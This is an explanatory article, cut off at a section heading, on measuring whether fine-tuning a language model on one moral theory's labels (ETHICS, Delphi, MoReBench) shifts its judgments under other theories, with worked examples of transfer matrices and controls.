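# Does training a language model on one moral theory's judgments change its answers under other theories?

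## What is being asked, and what could the answer be?

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. The best known are utilitarianism, which focuses on the well-being an act produces; deontology, which focuses on duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which focuses on character. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up elements of all three from the text they are trained on. A developer can then train a model further on judgments from just one theory. This might leave the model's answers under the other theories unchanged, improve them, or shift them towards the theory used in the training. A company that trains a chatbot to follow rules strictly would want to know which of these happens, because the training may also change how the chatbot weighs consequences.

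### One lie, three theories

An old example shows how sharply the theories can disagree. A man with a drawn sword is hunting someone who has hidden in a householder's room. He asks whether his victim is there and threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no. A lie would probably save the victim. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, traces the case to the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and explains that the threat is included to rule out silence.

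Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), no amount of good can justify certain choices. Immanuel Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), included lying among them, so the householder must tell the truth. Kant did not think the murderer deserved the truth, but he argued that a lie wrongs people in general because it makes all declarations a little less credible, and rights that rest on contracts depend on that credibility. He added that the liar is responsible for whatever follows. If the victim has slipped out, and the murderer leaves because of the lie and kills him in the street, the householder could justly be accused of causing his death. Other deontologists disagree. Timmermann quotes an anonymous Kantian,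 writing before Kant's essay, who held that one must lie here. A dataset's "deontological answer" is therefore one that some deontologists give and others may reject.

For a utilitarian, the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. John Stuart Mill, in *What Utilitarianism Is* (1863), held that every lie weakens the trust on which social life rests, and that people should keep the rule against lying even when breaking it would be convenient. But he allowed exceptions, and the householder should lie under one that is very nearly this case: keeping information from a wrongdoer when only a denial will do it and when it spares someone great and undeserved harm.

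A virtue ethicist asks what a person of good character would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), an honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason against saying something, though perhaps not an overriding one. Compassion, however, favors lying here. To decide, the person needs practical wisdom, an experienced person's grasp of which features of a situation matter most. Most virtue ethicists would presumably expect such a person to lie, which agrees with Mill's verdict but doesn't rely on adding up anyone's well-being.

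Moral theories agree on most everyday cases. If someone plainly needs help, according to the same encyclopedia entry, the utilitarian points to well-being, the deontologist to a rule such as "do unto others", and the virtue ethicist to charity, but all of them help. A conflict item is a test question on which two theories require different answers, as Kant's and Mill's do on the murderer's question.

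### What the ETHICS dataset asks

Much of the research relies on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has one part for each of the three theories, one for justice and one for commonsense morality. Justice here means impartiality (treating like cases alike) and desert (giving people what they deserve). Commonsense morality is the standards that most people accept by intuition. It is not a theory, and it can draw on rules, consequences and character.

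The table gives an invented item in the format of each task.

| Task | What the model must decide | Invented item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for unequal treatment, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves? | "I usually lend my neighbour my ladder, but not today, because he was wearing a green jumper." | Unreasonable |
| Deontology | Is this a reasonable excuse from a request, or a reasonable duty of a role? | Asked to water the balcony plants, someone objects that it has rained on them all morning. | Reasonable |
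| Virtue ethics | Does the trait fit the character's behaviour? | "Ines found a phone on the bus and sold it that evening." Trait: dishonest. | It fits |
| Utilitarianism | Which situation is more pleasant for the person in it? | "I missed my train, and the next came in five minutes", or "I missed my train, and the next came in three hours." | The five-minute wait |
| Commonsense morality | Did the narrator do something they clearly should not have done? | "I read my sister's diary while she was in the shower." | Yes |

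Two of these tasks don't require a model to judge whether an act is right or wrong. In the utilitarian task, the model picks the more pleasant of two situations. Nobody in them has to choose an act, and only the well-being of the person in the situation counts. In the virtue task, the model decides whether a trait word fits a behaviour, and the right answer about Ines is yes even though selling the phone was wrong. A model could do well on both tasks without being able to judge whether the householder may lie.

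The tasks also train different outputs. In four of them, the model learns to choose between two labels. In the utilitarian task, Hendrycks and colleagues trained it to assign a number *U*(*s*) to each scenario *s* by lowering −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)). Here *s*₁ is the more pleasant scenario, *s*₂ is the less pleasant one, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The quantity gets smaller as *U*(*s*₁) increases relative to *U*(*s*₂).

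In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue that the tasks do not measure the theories at all. Every serious theory has room for rules, pleasures and character traits, and the theories differ in which of these they treat as basic. A rule utilitarian, for example, also follows rules, but picks the ones with the best consequences. The deontology items test only whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it can identify why the rule holds. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both philosophers by training, also relabelled 100 items from each of the three theory-based tasks. They disagreed with 19% of the utilitarian labels and found that 18% of the deontology items could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. A model that improves on "ETHICS deontology" may therefore have improved at little besides judging excuses and job duties.

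Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out moral dilemmas. They label "I broke into a building" as wrong, even though a firefighter might have to do it. Workers also relabelled the items so that the team could discard those on which people disagreed. These choices make the labels more reliable, but they probably also leave the dataset with few items on which moral theories conflict, which would best show one theory displacing another.

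### Changing a model and looking inside it

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine what each layer does. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. For each example, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. Because the same weights produce all the model's answers, fine-tuning on deontology can change its answers under utilitarianism. Cross-theory transfer is a change in a model's answers under one theory caused by training on another. It is positive if those answers get better by the tested theory's own standard and negative if they get worse.

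Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studies OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers, each of which works with 2,048 numbers at a time. Averaging a layer's activations over a text gives one point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Texts about kind acts may lie towards one side of this space and texts about cruel acts towards the other. A direction is a line along which some property appears to vary in this way. Researchers usually measure how similar two directions are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

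A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) uses the standard linear kind, which computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activations and *w* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples. The result is an estimated probability, for instance that an act is acceptable, and *w* is a direction in activation space. Fitting a probe does not change the model. High accuracy means that the activations contain enough information to predict the label, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

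Steering tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. Researchers add a steering vector *v* to the activations while the model answers, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If the answers change in the expected way, the direction affects the model's behaviour. A common way to compute *v* is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as with and without an instruction to reason like a Kantian, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

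### Three hypotheses

A simple formula helps to keep the possible answers apart. Suppose that a model's leaning towards "right" on a case *x*, when it answers under a theory *T*, is the sum

*S_T*(*x*) = *a_T* · *m*(*x*) + *r_T*(*x*).

The term *m*(*x*) is moral valence, a general good-or-bad signal that is the same under every theory. The number *a_T*, which is zero or more, is the signal's weight under theory *T*, and *r_T*(*x*) is any reasoning specific to *T*. Nobody has shown that a model works by such a simple sum, but it is easy to derive predictions from.

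**One signal for all theories.** On this hypothesis, *r_T* is zero and training on deontology works entirely through *m*. Where the theories agree, a better *m* improves the answers under both. Where they conflict, the utilitarian answers move towards the deontological ones. For example, a model trained on Kant's verdicts would call the householder's lie wrong whichever theory the question concerned. A single signal gives the same answer under every theory, so the model must get each conflict item wrong under one of them, both before and after training. Current chatbots can report both Kant's verdict on the householder's lie and Mill's, so the strict form of the hypothesis already fails for questions that name a theory. It could still hold for questions that name no theory, like those in ETHICS, and for a model's own judgments, as distinct from its knowledge of what philosophers wrote.

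**Separate reasoning for each theory.** Under this hypothesis, *a_T* is zero. Training on deontology changes only the deontological *r*, so utilitarian answers should stay the same on both agreeing and conflict items. But the model still has to apply one kind of moral reasoning to each question, and training on deontology could make deontological reasoning its default. Its answers to questions that name no theory would then change, even though its utilitarian reasoning was intact. A clean test of this hypothesis therefore has to specify which theory the model should apply.

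**A shared signal with smaller theory-specific parts.** Under this hypothesis, both the shared signal *m*(*x*) and the theory-specific part *r* affect the score. If training on deontology changes the signal by Δ*m*(*x*), the utilitarian score shifts by *a_U* · Δ*m*(*x*), where *a_U* is the signal's weight under utilitarianism. When the two theories agree on an item, this shift improves the utilitarian answers, though normally by less than the deontological ones, which also gain from their own *r*. When the theories conflict, the shift favours the deontological answer while the utilitarian *r* favours the utilitarian one, and the model's answer flips only if the shift exceeds the margin by which it previously favoured the utilitarian answer. Transfer should also differ between pairs of theories. This is probably the most plausible of the three hypotheses and certainly the easiest to defend,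 because almost any middling result fits it, so only measurements of how large each part is would support it.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three geometric patterns that correspond closely to these hypotheses. In "collapse", the cosines between the directions for different moral categories are near 1. In "isolation" they are near 0, and in "integration" they are in between, with some structure. His categories are moral foundations such as care, fairness and loyalty, which come from psychology and are not moral theories, so his results apply to the question only by analogy.

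Xu and colleagues also predict that if a model had only one good-or-bad dimension, probes would transfer uniformly between theories. That would follow if every task were to judge behaviour as good or bad, but the virtue task is to judge whether a trait word fits the behaviour. "Dishonest" fits selling the phone and "honest" fits handing it in, so the right answer is yes both times, even though one act is bad and the other good. A probe for good or bad behaviour could therefore fail on virtue items simply because they test something else, which makes uneven transfer weaker evidence against a single dimension than it seems.

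### The deflationary possibility

All three hypotheses assume that the model learns something about morality from its training. It may instead learn the wording or answer format of a dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, they used one template for both justice and deontology, asking whether most people would find a statement reasonable or unreasonable to say. A model that learned to handle such questions on one task could improve on the other without learning anything about morality. If the model learns only wording and format, transfer should be greater between datasets with similar formats and should shrink when researchers reword the questions. On conflict items, its answers might shift towards a particular label or answer position, but they should not shift consistently towards the trained theory's verdict.

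There is some reason to take this seriously. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compares models trained to rank texts with models trained to imitate them. The ranking models did better on the utilitarian task, which is itself a ranking task, but the two kinds of model did about equally well on the four yes-or-no tasks. Xu and colleagues found that their probes' predictions for a scenario correlated poorly with their predictions for its paraphrase. When they steered a model along the probes' directions, its preference between option A and option B changed, but its accuracy did not improve.

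A genuine shared signal might still not be moral. Good acts tend to be pleasant and bad ones unpleasant, so a signal for pleasantness could pass for moral valence, and the labels in the utilitarian task record pleasantness directly. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models mix up moral value with other kinds of good, tested this explanation. It found that pleasantness may contribute to the mixing of moral with economic value in some models, but does not explain the mixing in general. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single axis on which both "good" and "true" register, which would make the signal broader than moral value and closer to assent. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), the dominant component of the vectors for different theories aligns with a generic request to apply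 some ethical framework. That component could reflect the instruction to use a theory rather than any representation of good or bad.

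## How can an effect on another theory's answers be measured?

The obvious method is to test a model under every theory, train it on one theory's judgments, and test it again. A transfer matrix sets out the results. Each row stands for a theory used in training and each column for a theory used in testing, and the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

*T_ij* = *s_j*(after training on *i*) − *s_j*(before training).

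Here *s_j* is the model's score on theory *j*, usually the percentage of test items that it answers correctly by that theory's standard. The diagonal entries, where *i* and *j* are the same, show how much training on a theory improved the model's score on that theory. The other entries measure cross-theory transfer. The matrix need not be symmetric, since training on deontology could help with utilitarian questions more than training on utilitarianism helps with deontological ones.

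### Ruling out effects that are not moral

A researcher can train a second copy of the model on non-moral data in the same format to separate what the model learns about morality from what it learns about a dataset's wording and format. The deontology task in ETHICS asks whether an excuse is reasonable, so its control might ask whether an explanation is reasonable, such as "The bread didn't rise because the yeast was old." The utilitarian task ranks two scenarios, so its control should also rank two things, perhaps journeys by length. The table shows how such controls can change how we interpret a matrix. Its numbers are invented and give changes in percentage points.

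| Trained on | Deontology test | Utilitarian test |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology judgments | +15 | +4 |
| Non-moral questions with the same labels | +6 | +3 |
| Utilitarian rankings | −2 | +12 |
| Non-moral rankings | −5 | +7 |

The score on the utilitarian test rises 4 points after training on deontology and 3 points after training on non-moral questions with the same labels, so the moral content accounts for only 1 point. The score on the deontology test falls 2 points after utilitarian training but 5 points after training on non-moral rankings, so the ranking format lowered the score and the utilitarian content raised it by 3 points.

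Chance also affects the results, because two fine-tuning runs on the same data usually produce slightly different models, for instance because the examples arrive in a different random order. Suppose that five runs give changes of +4, +1, −2, +5 and +2 points for the same entry. Someone who did only the fourth run would report a gain of 5 points. The mean of all five is +2, with a standard error of about 1.2 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to +5.4, so the true effect could be zero.

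Finally, the test needs reworded items, to check that a gain does not depend on phrases that recur in the training data.

### When two theories agree on most items

Even a well-controlled entry in the matrix can mislead if the two theories usually give the same answer. Suppose theories A and B agree on 80 of 100 two-choice test questions and conflict on the other 20. Before training, a model scores 70% by B's standard, getting 60 of the agreement questions and 10 of the conflict questions right. After a researcher trains it to follow A perfectly, it gets all 80 agreement questions right by B's standard and all 20 conflict questions wrong. The matrix shows a 10-point gain on B, although the model's accuracy on the conflict questions fell from 50% to zero.

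The same training can also look harmful. A model that starts at 95% on B and ends up following A perfectly falls to 80%, a loss of 15 points. In general, a model that follows A perfectly scores *q* on B, where *q* is the share of items on which the theories agree, so the entry is positive if the model started below *q* and negative if it started above. Two studies could report opposite kinds of transfer just because one used a stronger model.

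The remedy is to report the two kinds of item separately. If *a* is the model's accuracy on agreement items and *c* its accuracy on conflict items, its score on B is

*s_B* = *q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *c*,

and *c* is the number that shows whether one theory has displaced the other. Measuring it well takes many conflict items. With only 20, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. ETHICS is poorly suited to this, because it leaves out moral dilemmas and because each item has a label from one task only. Somebody would first have to label the same items under two theories.

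### All-or-nothing scoring in ETHICS

ETHICS also scores its tasks in different ways, which makes the columns of a transfer matrix hard to compare. For justice, deontology and virtue ethics, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped related items and gave credit only when a model got the whole group right. They counted correctly ranked pairs for utilitarianism and individual correct answers for commonsense morality. Random guessing therefore scores 50% on utilitarianism and commonsense morality but only 6.3% on justice and deontology, where a model must guess all four answers in a group correctly (0.5⁴).

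If errors are independent, a model with item accuracy *p* gets all four items in a group right with probability *p*⁴. Raising item accuracy from 85% to 90% then raises the reported score from 52% to 66%, but near chance, an increase from 50% to 55% lifts it only from 6% to 9%. On the utilitarian task, a five-point rise in item accuracy always raises the score by five points. Someone who compared the raw scores could conclude that training on utilitarianism helps deontology far more than the reverse, even if the change per item was identical.

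Accuracy levels are also hard to compare across theories. ALBERT-xxlarge, one of the early language models that Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 64.1% on deontology and 81.9% on utilitarianism. This gap doesn't show that the model is much better at utilitarianism, because the deontology score counts only groups in which the model got all four items right. If errors were independent, 64.1% of groups would correspond to about 89% of single items. But errors within a group are unlikely to be independent, because its items share a scenario. Without that assumption, the item accuracy could be anywhere from 64%, if the model got all four items wrong in every failed group, to 91%, if it missed only one in each.

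For the virtue task, researchers should report both item accuracy and the official score, which counts a group of items as correct only if every answer in it is right. Each scenario comes with five traits, of which normally one fits, so a model that always answers "does not fit" gets 80% of the items right but none of the groups. Training that only made a model give that answer more often could therefore raise its item accuracy on virtue ethics while its official score fell to zero.

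### Measuring two inclinations separately

If a model rejects harmful but beneficial acts more often after training, conflict items alone can't show whether its aversion to harm has grown or its concern for good outcomes has shrunk. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) addresses the same ambiguity in people by adapting process dissociation, a technique from memory research. The technique compares cases in which two tendencies favour the same response with cases in which they favour different ones.

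Conway and Gawronski used ten pairs of dilemmas. Each pair has an incongruent version, which corresponds to a conflict item, and a congruent version, which corresponds to an agreement item. In one incongruent version, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. Reluctance to cause harm counts against swerving, but concern for the outcome counts in favour. The congruent version replaces the old lady with a group of children, so both considerations count against swerving.

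Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, set out the model behind the method. With probability *U*, the utilitarian inclination decides the answer. Otherwise the deontological inclination decides it with probability *D*, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. On agreement items both inclinations lead to rejection, and on conflict items only the deontological one does, so

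P(reject | agreement) = *U* + (1 − *U*) · *D*

P(reject | conflict) = (1 − *U*) · *D*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and dividing the conflict rate by 1 − *U* gives *D*:

*U* = P(reject | agreement) − P(reject | conflict)

*D* = P(reject | conflict) / (1 − *U*).

Now suppose that two researchers fine-tune copies of a model on deontological judgments and get these invented results.

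| | Rejects harm, agreement items | Rejects harm, conflict items | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Copy 1, after | 95% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Copy 2, after | 80% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.76 |

Both copies now reject harm on 65% of conflict items, so an ordinary score shows the same 15-point shift towards deontology for both. In copy 1, the deontological inclination grew and the utilitarian one did not change. Only in copy 2 did training on one theory weaken another, because the utilitarian inclination fell by half while the deontological one barely changed.

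In people, the utilitarian and deontological scores seem to vary separately. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered only the utilitarian inclination, and that inducing empathy raised only the deontological one. Ludwig and colleagues found that people were more deontological and less utilitarian when the harm was a means to the good outcome than when it was a side effect. The usual measure, the share of harmful acts that people accept, did not show these separate effects.

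Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo (2020), in *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, tested the method on 1,010 people and found its scores too unreliable for comparing individuals. They also point out that *D* is calculated from *U*, so a lack of correlation between them doesn't prove that two separate processes exist. They further object that the method gives every dilemma equal weight, even though killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war is very different from swerving into an old lady. These objections concern individual scores more than group averages, but a fine-tuned model is in effect an individual. A researcher can reduce the noise by asking a model far more questions than a person would tolerate, but unlike dilemmas would still be weighted equally.

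A chatbot's general habit of saying no may also be mistaken for deontology. A model that calls every proposed act unacceptable has *U* = 0 and *D* = 1, so it would score as fully deontological. Reversing half the questions ("Would it be wrong to swerve?") would expose a habit of answering no, but not a reluctance to endorse any action. To measure that reluctance, psychologists have extended the method with a third number for the preference for doing nothing. In either version, "deontological" means little more than reluctance to do harm, so testing for Kant's verdict on the householder's lie would need a different set of dilemmas.

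### Verdicts and reasons

On agreement items, a utilitarian and a Kantian give the same verdict, so only their reasons distinguish them. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Researchers scored verdicts in all but one of the papers, asked for a justification in 48%, and tested in only 19% whether a model could adjust its moral outlook on request, for example by adopting a named theory.

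MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset, gives a model short scenarios with two possible actions, some with an obvious answer and others ambiguous. It records which action the model prefers but does not grade the reasoning, and it can show how steady a preference is. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a model on the ambiguous scenarios before and after using reinforcement learning to train it to argue about moral questions. Swapping the order of the two options changed 14.3% of the original model's verdicts and 6.6% of the trained model's. But the training hardly changed how often the model sided with the narrator (45.3% before, 44.0% after), and it made the model slightly more likely to accept a user's framing. Fine-tuning can evidently make verdicts steadier without making them better, and steadier answers alone could change the entries of a transfer matrix.

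*MoReBench* (2025) grades reasoning directly. Some of its 1,000 dilemmas come from existing collections of everyday problems and of risky situations for AI systems, and others were built from ethics literature and debate cases. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for a good analysis, such as naming a certain affected party, and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the criteria. Another language model judges whether a response meets each one. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. The scoring appears not to favor particular verdicts: when experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 cases, the average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 on a scale whose maximum is 1. A model could therefore reverse its verdicts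 after training and keep the same MoReBench score, so a transfer study needs to measure both verdicts and reasoning.

*MoReBench* has a companion set of 150 dilemmas in which the prompt names the theory to apply, as a clean test of whether a model can reason separately under each theory requires. The 2025 models did best on Kantian deontology (65.9 on average) and Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism (64.8), and significantly worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7), which derives morality from agreements that self-interested people would make. *MoReBench* suggests that the top two theories may be more common in academic writing, or that training on human preferences favours them. It's also possible that their dilemmas were easier, since each theory had its own 30 dilemmas and its own criteria. Differences in difficulty would matter less in a transfer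 matrix, which compares a model's scores on the same items before and after training.

The way a model answers can matter more. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write lists of criteria, as the experts had, instead of free-form answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, covered 86.2% of the experts' points in its lists but scored 53.5% with its ordinary answers. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's rule about generality, and that rewriting those criteria raised scores by 18.4 points on average. So if training on one-word labels made a model's answers shorter, its score for utilitarian reasoning could fall by many points even if it could still apply utilitarianism just as well.

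### Changes of wording, and changes of meaning

A rewording control matters more when a model is easily swayed by wording, as older models were. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) gave Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed, including those about age, sex and the number of lives saved. Fine-tuning that made a model favour a different letter could cause an equally large change in its answers that had nothing to do with morality.

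Small edits affect larger models less, but the form of the question still matters. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Surface edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the noise, because the models changed 4–13% of their verdicts when asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time when the study varied the position of the instructions or whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict. Anyone who tests a model before and after training should therefore use the same prompt both times, then repeat the comparison with a different prompt.

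Two studies of newer models found little effect from paraphrasing. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 paraphrased prompts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded medical dilemmas for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, fewer than 9% of decisions changed, which was not statistically different from the 3% that changed when the same question was repeated without rewording. But researchers who fine-tune models or study their activations often use much smaller ones, for which the older results may be a better guide.

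A model can also fail by reacting too little to a change in meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small edits that changed the meaning of 30 scenarios, and had people and models rate both versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing this to "to shave him" raised the average human rating from −2.94 to 0.48, but the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only rose from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all the scenarios, human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model. The newer models in the medical study did much better on a comparable check, changing their decisions far more often when the edit reversed what a patient valued.

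Rewording controls are not enough on their own, because a model that ignores small edits will pass any test that checks only whether its answers stay the same. A good test set needs both paraphrases that should not change the answer and small edits that should.

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with colleagues, make a similar but broader case in *Nature* (2026), calling for tests designed to expose models' failures as well as tests that confirm what they can do. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained the reasoning to his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026). Moral performance means giving appropriate answers, while moral competence means giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Models have been trained on most of the familiar dilemmas and the commentary on them, so good answers to those are weak evidence of competence. Haas and colleagues want new questions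 in which researchers vary some features that matter morally and others that don't. For example, it matters whether a lie is part of a surprise party, but not whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

This idea is useful for studying cross-theory transfer because the theories disagree about which features matter. The number of people a lie would save matters a great deal to a utilitarian and not at all to Kant. A researcher could ask a model for the utilitarian verdict on the householder's lie with one person hiding in the house, then five, then fifty, and also vary the harm the lie does. If the answers changed with these factors before training on deontology but not afterwards, the training would have damaged the model's utilitarian reasoning, even if most of its verdicts were still correct.

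## Does learning one theory's labels help a model predict another's?

The simplest way to teach a model a moral theory is supervised fine-tuning on cases labelled with the correct answers. The most direct test of cross-theory transfer would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on each of the five ETHICS tasks and test every copy on all five. The resulting matrix would have 25 entries, 20 of them for copies tested on a task they weren't trained on. Nobody appears to have published this matrix for fine-tuned models. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) comes closest, with results for three of those 20 entries but no scores from before training. Xu and colleagues produced a five-by-five matrix for probes, but fitting a probe doesn't change the model.

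### Training and testing on the same task

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on the ETHICS tasks and tested them on new items of the same kinds. For comparison, they also tested GPT-3, which saw a few examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, and a simple model that averages numerical representations of a text's words, ignoring their order. Each cell below gives the percentage score on the ordinary test set, then on a "hard" one.

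| Task | Random guessing | Word averaging | GPT-3, not fine-tuned | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 10.3 / 6.6 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 18.2 / 9.7 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue ethics | 8.2 / 8.2 | 8.5 / 8.1 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 40.6 / 13.5 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
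| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 42.6 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 62.9 / 44.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 88.5 / 51.1 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |

These scores show that the models could learn every task to some degree, but they don't measure transfer. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the hard set to reduce the number of items that a model can answer from superficial cues, and BERT-base's commonsense score fell from 86.5% on the ordinary set to 48.7% on the hard set, slightly worse than guessing. The filter itself explains some of that drop, because it selects items that models find difficult. Still, cues in the wording evidently help models score well on the ordinary set. Workers on the same crowdsourcing site wrote most of the items, so similar cues could carry over from one task to another and look like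 moral transfer.

Hendrycks and colleagues also examined what RoBERTa-large had learned from the utilitarian task. In a trolley problem where pulling a lever diverts a train from three people to one, the model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9. It therefore favored the option that most utilitarians would choose, even though the dataset deliberately leaves out such dilemmas. But it also scored winning $100,000 (15.2) above winning $101,101 (11.5), and it rated "Everyone on Earth died" as better than the narrator having a severe car accident, a grave error by utilitarian standards. The task covered only how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, which may be why the model did not count everyone else.

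Newer models start from much higher scores. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored over 90% on commonsense morality and utilitarianism, but only 44.5% on virtue ethics, where one wrong answer makes a whole group of items count as wrong. In a transfer study using such a model, scores on two of the five tasks could rise by less than ten points, so even helpful training would have little visible effect on them.

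### What Delphi's head start means

The language model Delphi learned everyday moral judgments before it was trained on any of the theories. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, so that it would call "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. They started from Unicorn, a version of the general language model T5-11B (11 billion parameters) that had been trained on commonsense questions. They then fine-tuned Delphi, Unicorn and T5-11B on 100 examples from each ETHICS task. The scores are again for the ordinary and hard test sets.

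| Task | Delphi | Unicorn | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55.6 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 36.3 | 33.9 / 21.1 |
| Deontology | 49.6 / 31.0 | 24.7 / 17.5 | 16.9 / 11.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 29.5 / 18.2 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 1.6 / 0.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 84.9 / 76.0 | 80.3 / 70.2 | 82.8 / 70.4 |
| Commonsense | 81.0 / 69.0 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 69.9 / 55.4 |

Delphi is Unicorn plus the moral judgments, so the gap between their scores shows what those judgments added. On the ordinary test set, the gap is largest for deontology, at 25 points, and smallest for utilitarianism, at under five. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates this contrast. If errors were independent, Delphi's 49.6% on deontology would correspond to getting about 84% of single items right and Unicorn's 24.7% to about 70%, a gap of 14 points. T5-11B's virtue score is below the 8.2% that Hendrycks and colleagues give for guessing, as expected of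 a model that nearly always answered that a trait does not fit. The commonsense row is not a fair test of transfer, because Delphi's original training data already included the short items from that task.

Jiang and colleagues describe these results as a transfer of knowledge to other moral frameworks, and Delphi did score higher after the same 100 examples. But the table doesn't show whether training on everyday judgments had changed Delphi's answers to deontology questions before it saw any deontology examples. Delphi and Unicorn may both have started near 6%, with Delphi then learning faster, or Delphi may already have been at 45%, with the examples adding little. The everyday judgments would have improved Delphi's answers without any deontology training only if it started well ahead. Testing Delphi just before the 100 examples would have shown whether it did.

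The head start may not depend on moral theory either. Jiang and colleagues also trained the three models on 100 examples from the first round of a hate speech dataset and tested them on all four rounds. Delphi had an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 72.4 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for Unicorn and 64.5 for T5-11B. The three scored about the same on the first round, and Delphi's advantage came from the rounds it had not trained on. Delphi may have learned broadly what people find objectionable, which would help it recognize both bad excuses and insults.

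### Three models, each trained on one theory

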